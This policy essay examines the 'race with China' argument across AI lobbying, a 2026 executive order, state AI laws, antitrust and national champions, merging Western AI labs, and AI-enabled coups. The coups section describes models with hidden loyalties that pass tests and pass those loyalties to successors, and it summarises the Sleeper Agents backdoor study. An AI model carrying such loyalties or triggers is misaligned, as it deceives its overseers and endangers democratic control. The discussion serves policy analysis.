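Some of the lobbying targeted voters. In 2025 the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race with China. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, argued that a "patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would slow American innovation and let China surge ahead. That August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). It raised over $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", according to Transformer.

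That slogan is too vague to count as an argument against a particular rule. But $100 million could discourage legislators from proposing rules at all, and there would be no record of why they didn't. Counting only the bills that companies defeated could therefore understate their influence.

In March 2025, OpenAI warned that the AI race would be over without fair use. This warning was much more specific because it concerned existing copyright law. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, did not mention copyright. The administration was committed to winning the race, but it did not give OpenAI everything it had asked for in the name of beating China.

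### An executive order, cancelled and then signed

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required companies to report basic safety information. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks said R1 showed that Trump had been right, because Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". But Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke the order, so Sacks was using China to justify a decision that Trump had made before R1 came out.

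The executive order of May 2026 is better evidence. After Anthropic limited the release of Mythos because of its hacking abilities, officials spent weeks negotiating a voluntary system for developers to give security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Anthropic and OpenAI supported the system.

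Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, describe the draft as about as modest a measure as the federal government could write. Most of it directed agencies to strengthen their own defences against cyberattack. It also specified that nothing in the section on testing authorised a mandatory licence for new models.

Trump called off the signing on 21 May, about three hours before the ceremony, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. He told reporters "we're leading China, we're leading everybody", and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all spoken to him since the previous evening. Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary reviews could turn into licensing, slow American developers and give China the lead.

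Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quoted a source with a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation". An industry source also asked why the Treasury would lead the work on security flaws, and whether companies could still share their models with allied governments for testing.

Trump signed a new version of the order on 2 June, the Associated Press reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) described it as nearly identical to the leaked draft. But *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found that the maximum period of early government access had fallen from 90 days to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

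The opponents therefore delayed a voluntary scheme by twelve days and got its maximum review period cut by two-thirds in the next draft. Trump publicly gave China as his reason for the delay. This is fairly strong evidence that the argument about China helped to weaken the scheme, although Trump may have wanted to weaken it anyway.

Not all the companies that built the most capable models benefited. Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the order, while Musk and Zuckerberg, who run competing developers, had lobbied against it. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI laboratory supported a coordinated slowdown, but Trump rejected it. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes Trump's refusal partly to competition with China. By then he was using the argument about rival states against some of the executives who had helped popularise it.

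### Laws that passed anyway

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York has since enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, and Illinois has SB 315. Companies had spent much of 2025 warning that state laws would help China, but the warnings did not stop these ones.

But SB 53 is milder than SB 1047. It relies mainly on disclosure and does not require developers to be able to shut their models down. After SB 1047 failed, the sponsors of SB 53 may have asked for less because of the opposition to the earlier bill. If so, the China argument could have helped weaken SB 53 even though it did not stop it from becoming law.

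### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A company's use of its model to influence an election would not meet these conditions.

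The Commerce Department would need a court order to block anything. The court would have to consider how the order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

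Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53. It would go further and bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risks. It would also let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quoted Anthropic's spokesperson as saying the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Hashim, a critic of the bill, thought it was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and the risks of automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

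Hashim explains the bill without reference to China, saying that Anthropic wanted to protect itself after the executive branch had targeted it. This is plausible, since in June the Commerce Department had ordered the company to cut off foreign users from two of its models. A developer can have strong reasons to limit the government's power over it even without a foreign rival, so defeating the China argument would not by itself produce strict rules.

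### What the rules would cost

Opponents of AI rules who cite China assume that a rule would slow American developers enough to matter. The blogger Scott Alexander tried to calculate the slowdown in his Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He accepted for the sake of argument that there is a race, and reasoned as follows.

1. The United States has about ten times as much compute as China, which is worth a lead of one to two years.
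2. SB 53, the RAISE Act and a federal proposal by Dean Ball mostly ask the largest developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for catastrophic abilities and report dangerous results.
3. Two nonprofits that run similar tests, METR and Apollo Research, have budgets of roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. A large company might spend $25 million on the same work.
4. Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most about 0.1%.
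5. People at AI companies told Alexander that staff, complexity and delay would raise the figure to about 1%. The next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1%.
6. With costs 2% higher, a tenfold advantage becomes an advantage of about 9.8 times.

If each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time to a lead, that 2% accounts for only three to six days of a one- to two-year lead.

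The conclusion holds even if Alexander's cost estimates are far off. If training cost only a tenth as much as he assumed, the same demands would add 20% to the cost, and America would still have more than eight times as much compute as China. He concedes that ten rules that each added 10% might change the outcome of a close race. Together they would double the cost of training and halve America's advantage.

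His starting figures are less certain. AI Futures Project estimated the compute advantage at five times, and by December 2026 the best public Chinese model was only about three months behind. But rules with a small cost would still shorten the lead very little. If a tenfold compute advantage gives a lead of only three months, a 2% cost would reduce it by less than a day.

Delay is a bigger problem for Alexander's 2% estimate, because a developer can't always make up for lost time by spending more. A company can hire more testers, but more chips will not shorten a 90-day government review, which is about as long as a three-month lead. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the review but accepted that it had a serious drawback, and cited a recent period in which developers released six models in three months, which could have overwhelmed the reviewers. Still, a company waiting to release a model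 could keep using it internally and start training the next one. The estimate does not cover rules that would stop or delay research.

He also compares safety rules with chip sales. IFP projected that one proposal to sell China advanced chips would have cut America's advantage in new compute in 2026 from 10–30 times to about 2 times. Sacks opposed safety rules because of China but supported selling chips there, and someone willing to accept such a large loss of compute should not be alarmed by a 2% effect from safety rules.

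Some safety rules might help America stay ahead of China. SB 53 makes large developers disclose how they protect unreleased model weights, which gives them a reason to guard against Chinese spies. Chips that report their location would make smuggling harder. Alexander supports the safety movement and has reason to play down the burden of its demands, but readers can check his arithmetic.

### Patchworks and leaky leads

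The argument that state laws slow America down is more convincing when applied to businesses that use AI than to companies that train frontier models. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required yearly discrimination assessments from institutions that used AI to make decisions about people. These institutions also had to notify the people affected and let them appeal. A large technology company could afford this, but a small clinic might decide not to use AI at all. If many states passed such laws with different definitions, a start-up would have to check its product against each one or build it to satisfy the strictest. Alexander accepts that rules like Colorado's could hurt America in its competition with China, because he expects China to do best at putting AI to use.

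Frontier developers do not yet face many conflicting state laws. OpenAI's count of 781 state bills in 2025 included many that would never become law, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose similar requirements on a few very rich companies. Conflicting state laws are also a reason to have one national rule, but the 2025 ban would not have created one.

Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, question whether a small loss of speed matters as much as opponents of regulation assume. Like Anthropic, they see a contest with no finish line. They argue that a country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it into submission, and that politicians who want this should say so.

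Without such a victory, Arbel and Tokson expect knowledge to spread too quickly for a lead to last. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it revealed little about how it had built the model. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Anthropic has also accused three Chinese companies of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its models. If Arbel and Tokson are right, faster development by American companies also helps China advance faster.

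Arbel and Tokson admit that some technologies do not leak this way. Countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make the most advanced chips, because the factories and manufacturing skills required are hard to copy. Frontier AI depends on those same chip-making machines, so an American lead based on compute could last longer than they suggest. They also expected recursive self-improvement to run into diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, but they wrote in May 2026, before the acceleration that Amodei described in September. If that acceleration continues, even a short lead could become very valuable.

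Arbel and Tokson's legal argument does not depend on these forecasts. Governments already weigh the benefits of leading an industry against its dangers when they regulate medicines, toxic chemicals and cars, and Arbel and Tokson want them to do the same for AI. Even a valuable lead may not justify skipping a 30-day test of a model that might be able to shut down hospitals. Legislators need rough estimates of how much delay a rule would cause and how much harm it would prevent, and a warning that a bill would "let China take the lead on AI" provides neither.

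## Does a democratic lead require a few very large firms?

A democratic lead in AI probably requires some very large firms, because almost nobody else can pay for the data centres. This does not mean governments should protect those firms from competition law or combine them into one project. The slogan that America needs national champions to beat China conflates three policies: permitting large firms to grow under the same laws as everyone else, shielding them by relaxing those laws because the country seems to need the firms, and merging several competing developers into one.

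According to the champion argument, training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, so only very large firms, or companies they finance, can afford it. If prosecutors break up one of these firms or cut into its profits, the argument goes, it will buy fewer chips and Chinese developers will catch up.

### From Facebook's notes to Google's trial

Technology executives were defending their companies' size this way before AI became so expensive. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate hearing described American technology companies as a "key asset for America" and said a break-up would strengthen Chinese companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (2018). He was milder in the hearing itself, where he called Chinese internet companies a "strategic and competitive threat" that American technology policy should consider, according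 to Quartz's *Zuckerberg’s talking points*. Neither version explains how separating Facebook from Instagram, for example, would win users for a Chinese company.

Sheryl Sandberg made the same argument on television in May 2019. According to Firstpost (2019), she also said that a break-up would not fix the problems people cared about, such as election security and data protection. That is a better objection to a break-up, and it has nothing to do with China. Sandberg also claimed that nobody would break up the Chinese companies, but the columnist Cox replied that Tencent and Alibaba had already spun off their music and financial arms.

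Days later Eric Schmidt said that Western "regulatory bias" was helping China. In remarks reproduced in Boing Boing's *Big Tech* (2019), he told a British newspaper that Chinese companies were growing faster than foreign ones and had higher valuations and more users. The claims about valuations and users were wrong for the biggest companies. Alphabet was worth nearly as much as Alibaba and Tencent combined, and Facebook had about twice as many users as Tencent's WeChat.

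*Why Monopolies Abroad Don't Justify Monopolies at Home* (Open Markets Institute, 2019) pointed out that the idea also had supporters in Europe, including the French and German finance ministers. In February 2019, the European Commission had blocked a merger between the train-makers Siemens and Alstom. Both governments had wanted the merger to create a champion against China's state-owned train manufacturer. The Commission had considered the threat from the Chinese company but did not expect it to enter the relevant European markets any time soon.

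According to Gizmodo, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, connected the argument to AI by telling CNN that big companies "are what are investing in AI the most" and can wait five or ten years for a return. By 2022 Schmidt was calling antitrust "a domestic issue" and competition with China "the real issue", according to Axios' *Eric Schmidt's China alarm* (2022). He admitted that the industry had excesses, but wanted laws against specific harms instead of break-ups. A year earlier, the commission he chaired had described the consolidation of the AI industry as a threat to American competitiveness. The commission worried, among other things, that a few companies were hiring away the talent, according to the AI Now Institute.

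The argument came up in court after Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. While the Justice Department was working out its demands, the think tank ITIF (2024) complained that breaking up Google would conflict with the Biden administration's own goal of leading in AI. The department later asked that Google sell its Chrome browser and its investments in AI companies, including a stake in Anthropic. Google replied that national security required it to keep the investments.

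In March 2025 the Justice Department dropped its demand that Google sell its AI investments and asked only for advance notice of Google's AI deals, according to Mintz's *DOJ Scraps Proposal to Require Google to Sell AI Investments* (2025). Google's plea may have persuaded the department. But a forced sale could also have hurt Anthropic, one of Google's competitors, which would give an antitrust lawyer a good reason to drop the demand without considering China.

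The Justice Department still wanted Google to sell Chrome. Google objected in *DOJ’s sweeping remedies would harm America’s economy and technological leadership* that the proposals would "hamstring how we develop AI" during a global race with China. Slater, the head of the department's antitrust division, answered in *Assistant Attorney General Gail Slater Delivers Remarks Before Opening Arguments* that nothing would advance AI faster than an open market "free from gatekeepers and monopolies". Both were arguing their side just before a trial, and neither offered evidence about how the remedies would affect the race with China. In September 2025, Judge Mehta let Google keep Chrome but barred exclusive distribution contracts and ordered the company to share some search data with competitors.

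### What size can buy

According to Fortune, by October 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were planning to spend as much as $740 billion on data centres and other capital that year, up from $650 billion in April. Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) put the four companies' spending for 2025 at $320 billion and China's expected spending on AI that year at $98 billion.

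Not all of this money goes into AI, but these figures are the best evidence for the champion argument. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on large companies for much of their compute. If Congress limited every technology company to a tenth of its present size, somebody else would have to build the data centres, and only the government has comparable funds.

The cost structure of AI also favours large firms. A developer pays to train a model once and can then sell it to a hundred million customers, so the training cost per customer falls as the business grows. Aircraft manufacturing is similar. European governments launched Airbus in 1970 and lent it money to develop new airliners, and it eventually matched Boeing. A champion can succeed where development costs are enormous and the world market has room for only a few producers. But Airbus had to win airlines away from an established American company,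 whereas the American technology giants are incumbents asking for protection.

Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment made the best national security case for very large firms in *The Antitrust Threat to National Security* (2019). He pointed to a huge cloud computing system that the Pentagon was planning for use on battlefields, which had only two eligible bidders, Amazon and Microsoft, because few companies could pay for protected data centres around the world. He added that popular services attract users from everywhere, including hostile ones, and that American law can compel the companies to hand over data on suspected foreign agents. If smaller American companies lost those users to Alibaba or Baidu, the intelligence agencies would lose the data.

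The first example is weaker now because the Pentagon cancelled the JEDI cloud contract in 2021 and divided its replacement among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in 2022. The Pentagon still needed very large suppliers, but it didn't have to depend on one or two.

Large firms might also protect model weights better and be easier to supervise, since a regulator can put experienced inspectors into four companies but not four hundred. However, the government's threats are less credible when it has few alternatives. If it relies on four developers, it can suspend one that breaks the rules and buy from the others, but suspending its only developer would stop its own work too, and the company knows this. Bateman himself complained that the giants had used their influence to avoid accountability.

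### What rivals add

Economists have argued for decades about whether big profits help or hinder innovation. In the 1940s, Joseph Schumpeter suggested that large firms with market power could best afford research. Kenneth Arrow replied in 1962 that a monopolist has less to gain from a new product, because the product partly replaces sales it already makes. A 2005 study of British companies by Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that innovation increased with competition up to a point and then declined. They argued that closely matched firms innovate to get ahead of one another, while a firm far behind may give up if competition would wipe out the reward for catching up.

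The leading AI developers are closely matched, so Aghion's result suggests that competition among them speeds up progress. The history of the American lead fits this. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017. OpenAI, then a small nonprofit, built its GPT models on it, and ChatGPT made Google hurry to release a chatbot. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. If the government had chosen Google as its champion in 2018 and protected it from challengers, Google might have built all this eventually, but a chatbot could damage its very profitable search business.

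OpenAI and Anthropic also took billions of dollars from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. So American AI development needed both rich companies and outsiders willing to compete with them, and a policy that removed either could have slowed it.

DeepSeek is a similar outsider, owned by a Chinese hedge fund. Phenomenal World describes its R1 model as far more efficient than OpenAI's, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value after R1's release. A small company can evidently get close to the frontier cheaply, but DeepSeek could learn from American models, and a House committee concluded that it had bought restricted Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore.

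A lack of competition can also make AI more expensive. According to Bologa's *AI Antitrust* (2026), the economists Susan Athey of Stanford and Fiona Scott Morton of Yale argue that market power in AI raises its price and lowers the wages of the workers it displaces. Anthropic treats domestic adoption as one of four fronts on which America competes with China, and businesses adopt less AI when it is expensive. A monopoly could therefore build the best model and still weaken America's position by slowing adoption.

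Boeing shows how hard it is to discipline a national champion. In 1997 US regulators allowed it to buy McDonnell Douglas, which left the country with one maker of large airliners. Critics often blame Boeing's later safety failures, including two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, partly on a change in culture after the merger. The government could fine Boeing and ground its aircraft, but it had no other American manufacturer to turn to.

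### AT&T, IBM and the fear of Japan

The Defense Department made a national security argument for AT&T, the telephone monopoly, after the Justice Department sued in 1949 to separate the company from its manufacturing arm. It objected that AT&T was vital to military research, and a 1956 settlement left the company intact but made it license its existing patents, mostly for free. The economist Martin Watzinger and colleagues later found that the licensing produced a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. They found no effect within the industry, where AT&T could still shut out competitors.

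The department sued again in 1974. Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, wanted the case dropped because the armed forces depended on AT&T's network. The prosecutors continued, and AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984. The armed forces kept their communications, and competing long-distance companies built national fibre-optic networks that later carried internet traffic.

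Defenders of large firms can point out that the United States no longer has a major maker of mobile network equipment, while China has Huawei. AT&T's old manufacturing business, renamed Lucent, merged with a French company in 2006. But the break-up of AT&T was at most one of several causes of this loss. AT&T spun off Lucent by choice twelve years after the break-up, and Lucent then got into trouble partly because it lent money to customers who went bankrupt.

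The Justice Department sued IBM, which dominated computing, in 1969 and dropped the case in 1982. In the first year of the case, IBM announced that it would sell software separately from its machines, which helped independent software companies grow. Historians disagree about how much the lawsuit influenced that decision. When IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, it bought the operating system from Microsoft and the processor from Intel.

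In those years the feared rival was Japan, whose government was supporting Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC against IBM. America kept its lead in computing largely through companies that were tiny or did not exist when the lawsuit began. Japan's experience also weakens the case for national champions. Mariko Sakakibara and Michael Porter found in a 2001 study that Japanese industries with stronger competition at home tended to do better in world trade.

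These changes took decades, and someone who expects recursive self-improvement could reply that a few months might now be decisive. But antitrust cases are slow too. The US government sued Google in 2020 and got a ruling on remedies five years later. If the contest with China will be over by 2028, a break-up that takes until 2031 could hardly affect the outcome. Merger control works faster, but it usually blocks new acquisitions, so the company keeps the chips and researchers it already has.

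### How China treats its own giants

American executives often say that China protects its technology giants, and it does protect them from foreign competition. Cecilia Rikap and Bengt-Åke Lundvall write in 360info that the Great Firewall, which keeps many foreign services out of China, was instrumental in helping Alibaba and Tencent catch up in AI. In 2017 the science ministry also assigned national AI work to particular companies: self-driving cars to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek.

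But the Chinese government has also acted against these companies. In 2020 new regulations forced Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group to cancel its stock market listing, and the authorities later restricted its financial business. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market position. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, suggested a motive in remarks quoted by the AI Now Institute, when she said of unchecked monopoly power that "its power can rival that of the state". The Communist Party was defending its own authority at least as much as consumers, so democracies should not copy its methods. Still, Beijing evidently didn't think it had to leave its largest companies alone to compete with America.

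The 2017 assignments also did not determine which companies would lead. Alibaba, one of the chosen companies, has built strong models, but DeepSeek and Moonshot were not chosen, and Moonshot had the best open-weight model in the world in December 2026. Competition among Chinese AI developers is so fierce that, according to Phenomenal World, Xi Jinping has tried to cool investment because officials fear a glut and price wars.

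China's advantage in size comes mostly from the country as a whole rather than from any one company. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that China's protected home market and vast factories give it a scale that the United States cannot match alone. It proposes that allied countries pool their demand and production. American AI chips already depend on allied suppliers, while China controls many of the magnets and batteries that robots need. Exempting Google or Amazon from antitrust law would not reduce either dependence.

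### When should security count in an antitrust case?

Security experts are now asking for a bigger role in competition policy. The think tank CSIS published two proposals in November 2026. In *National Security Cannot Be an Afterthought in Antitrust Enforcement*, Pearl (2026) wants experts to assess, before the government commits to a case, how a remedy would affect the American position against China. In *National Security and Competition Policy*, Surnow (2026) recommends two tests for judging the security effects of antitrust action and whether they justify going beyond the usual American standard, which is based mainly on harm to consumers.

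An early assessment is sensible because a judge should not learn halfway through a trial that a break-up would cut off a military supplier, but it should examine each remedy separately. In the Google case, selling Chrome would not have removed any chips from data centres, although it might have reduced the profits that pay for them. Forcing Google to sell its stakes in AI companies could have taken money directly from a frontier developer. The China argument was therefore much stronger against the forced sale of AI stakes, which prosecutors stopped seeking, than against the sale of Chrome, which they continued to seek.

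A security agency should advise on such cases but not have a veto. The Defense Department was AT&T's customer when it opposed the lawsuits, and customers tend to worry more about disruption to their supplier than about products nobody has invented yet. If a company could escape antitrust law by persuading an agency that it was indispensable, it would have good reason to make itself indispensable. Bateman's own rule is a reasonable compromise. It treats size and abuse of market power as separate questions, and requires any remedy for abuse to protect security.

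Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, for $12.93 billion. Bologa reports that the Justice Department is asking whether the deal would tie the site's developers to Nvidia's chips and software. European regulators are examining Nvidia's promise to keep the site open to other chip-makers. Hugging Face earns about $150 million a year, too little to trigger an automatic review in Brussels, so rules based on revenue can miss an important purchase. Blocking the deal would barely weaken the American lead, because Nvidia can go on designing the world's best AI chips without owning the site.

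Some AI companies want an exemption for the opposite purpose. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they have asked Congress and federal regulators for broad antitrust protection so that they can slow development together. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce usually break the law, so a coordinated slowdown may well need some legal protection. But the exemption could apply only to agreed safety measures, under government supervision, and leave prices, customers and mergers subject to ordinary antitrust law.

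Concentration could also increase without anyone deciding to favour champions. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a collapse like past ones in the railway industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. In a crash, a dominant firm could present buying a failing laboratory as a way to keep the laboratory's researchers and models out of Chinese hands. Sometimes this would be true, and regulators would need to know whether another buyer was available.

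### One Western project or several?

A government-led project of the kind Leopold Aschenbrenner expected, or a new Manhattan Project, could combine the leading American or Western developers into one. The research group Forethought examined this idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note it described as rough. After considering the effects on racing, security and the concentration of power, it tentatively concluded that a merger would probably do more harm than good.

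The main attraction of merging American AI developers is that the combined project could train models on all their chips. Suppose the United States has ten times as much compute as China, split equally among five American developers, while four Chinese developers split China's equally (the numbers of companies are invented). The largest American developer then has eight times as much compute as the largest Chinese one. If only the Americans merge, their advantage rises to 40 times. If China merges its developers too, the advantage falls to ten times, only slightly more than the original eight. Almost all of the gain therefore depends on China not merging its developers, and the Chinese government could probably do that faster than Congress could agree on a bill.

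Forethought lists other ways the gain could disappear. A single project might be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas, and it might provoke China to interfere, for example by blockading Taiwan. A bigger lead is also supposed to give developers time to slow down when AI becomes dangerous, but a government that had created the project to beat China would find it harder to pause.

Merging American AI companies into one project would reduce racing among them, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside the project could still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also helps safety in some ways, because companies look for faults in one another's systems and publish research to appear more responsible. A merger would remove the competitors best able to recognise a false safety claim.

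The security argument for merging is stronger than it first appears, because a thief needs to steal from only one developer. If four companies each have an independent 10% chance of losing their model weights in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 34%. A single project with government protection might have a much lower risk. But it would be a more valuable target, so foreign spies would try harder and sooner, and if it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies did. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several projects, but says its researchers are not experts on this.

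If each developer has its own chance of building a system that escapes control, having fewer developers also lowers the risk of such an accident. The benefit is smaller if they use similar methods and so make similar mistakes. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many researchers do. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher could accept most of the analysis and still prefer a single project, provided it went more slowly.

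Forethought's analysis leans more clearly against a single project when it considers power. A single project would have more resources than any company has now, no competitor pushing it to sell its best models cheaply, and closer ties to the government. Fewer independent experts could notice if insiders misused it. The government could write checks on its power into the project's rules, but Forethought doubts that rules alone would hold once the project became powerful. Competition limits companies today even when nobody enforces a rule, because a company that raises its prices loses customers to a competitor.

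Forethought argues that rising training costs point to fewer AI projects but not necessarily to one, contrary to the view that they make a merger inevitable. If the revenue from advanced AI is more than twice the cost of developing it, two companies can split the market and both profit. A government worried about one company getting too far ahead could require that company to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute.

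Intermediate designs are possible too. A central project could do only the most expensive stage of training and the safety tests, then share its models with many companies that adapt and sell them. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a collection of unfinished work, explores a joint project between governments, and one note tentatively finds the idea feasible and desirable. In a joint project, governments could at least watch one another, which a purely American project would not allow.

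Merging AI developers to stay ahead of China is a gamble that China will respond slowly. A government with several developers could still combine them later if it found evidence of a large Chinese crash programme. Splitting up a merged project would be much harder, because officials would be confronting the most powerful organisation in the country and would have no other developer to turn to.

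## Does the argument hide dangers of concentrated power inside democracies?

The rival-state argument assumes that an American company's lead in AI would give American voters control of AI, but it doesn't address who would control the company or the government. That assumption looked weaker in 2026, when the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to allow the use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Still, there is little sign that talk about China has reduced overall public scrutiny of AI companies. That scrutiny grew in the autumn of 2026, although much of it concerned unsafe AI rather than who holds power.

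### From an American lead to democratic control

An American lead would put voters in charge of AI only if the government could control the leading company and voters could control the government. Both conditions would still have to hold once a handful of people could use force with little help from others.

The government has some power over AI companies, since the Commerce Department was able to order Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026. Voters have some power over the government. But elections and courts can respond only to abuses that someone has discovered, and secrecy about military and intelligence work makes abuses harder to discover.

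People tend to take the condition about force for granted because using force has always required many helpers. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Commanders testified that they had not carried out orders to drag legislators out, and many soldiers held back. Legislators got into the building, some by climbing fences, and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. The constitution gave them that power, but they could use it only because the soldiers did not stop them. The vote would have been much harder to hold if the president had had armed drones that obeyed him.

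### How AI could make a coup easier

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI more capable than people could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. It describes three dangers: AI systems loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. This could begin without a plot. For example, an army might buy 10,000 armed drones and an AI system to direct them. The developer trains the system to follow the chain of command, which ends with the president, and nobody specifies what it should do if the president tells it to surround the Supreme Court. A human officer might refuse that order. The country that leads in AI could reach this point first because it would have the best systems.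 Its generals would also find it easier to justify each replacement of soldiers with AI if they feared that China was about to automate its own army.

Hidden loyalties are harder to notice. A chief executive or a few engineers could train a model to behave normally in every test but serve them when an opportunity arose. If that model helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Hubinger and colleagues demonstrated a simple version in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

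In the leading country, the army, the police and the ministries might all use models from the same few domestic companies, so one tampered model could reach all of them. Fear of a rival could also make the tampering harder to find. A company worried about Chinese spies might let only a dozen employees see how it trains its best model, which would leave few people who could notice anything wrong. But good security can stop a lone engineer from tampering, so the solution is to admit trustworthy auditors rather than relax security.

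A few people might also gain power by using systems that nobody else has. When Anthropic limited the release of Mythos because of its hacking abilities, it kept a dangerous tool away from criminals, but it also got to choose who could use it. With a much stronger system, insiders could hack their opponents, plan a legal strategy for postponing an election, and look for material to blackmail legislators. Their opponents would have no comparable system to help them detect or resist this.

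### Could a wider lead make this worse?

The danger inside a democracy depends heavily on whether several of its companies share the lead in AI or one company holds it alone. If five American companies are level with one another and two years ahead of China, each has the expertise to notice what the others are doing. If one company is two years ahead of everyone, nobody outside it has that expertise. Export controls hold back Chinese developers but don't keep American developers level with one another.

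A wider American lead over China could also leave the public with weaker AI. The best model that anyone can download is Chinese, and it is only months behind the best closed models. A newspaper, a court or an opposition party can run it on computers it controls, without permission from an American company or ministry. If chip controls pushed Chinese developers 24 months behind, and American companies did not release comparable open models, these groups would have to scrutinize the country's most powerful people with models two years behind the best closed ones.

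Supporters of a lead can reply that a close race is dangerous too. It would give a president an excuse to claim emergency powers and a company an excuse to skip an audit, so a comfortable lead could make domestic checks easier to keep. This is reasonable, but the lead helps only if someone uses it to maintain those checks. A wider lead also makes a domestic takeover more dangerous, because if a small group seized a country that already had a decisive strategic advantage, no foreign state would be strong enough to oppose it. The same policy could therefore lower the risk from China and raise the risk at home, and the rival-state argument includes only the first effect.

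Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers enforce rules against this kind of misuse, check their models for hidden loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. America could do all of this without giving up its lead in AI.

Their scenarios require more capable AI than anyone has yet deployed, and the people who build or buy such systems could still add safeguards. But a human coup could also make it easier for AI systems to take control. A commenter on the authors' online post pointed out that plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power, and could not easily use people to control those systems at the same time.

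### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested whether either could restrain the other. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of the paperwork, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to combat, and all four contracts provided for both sides to share information with each other.

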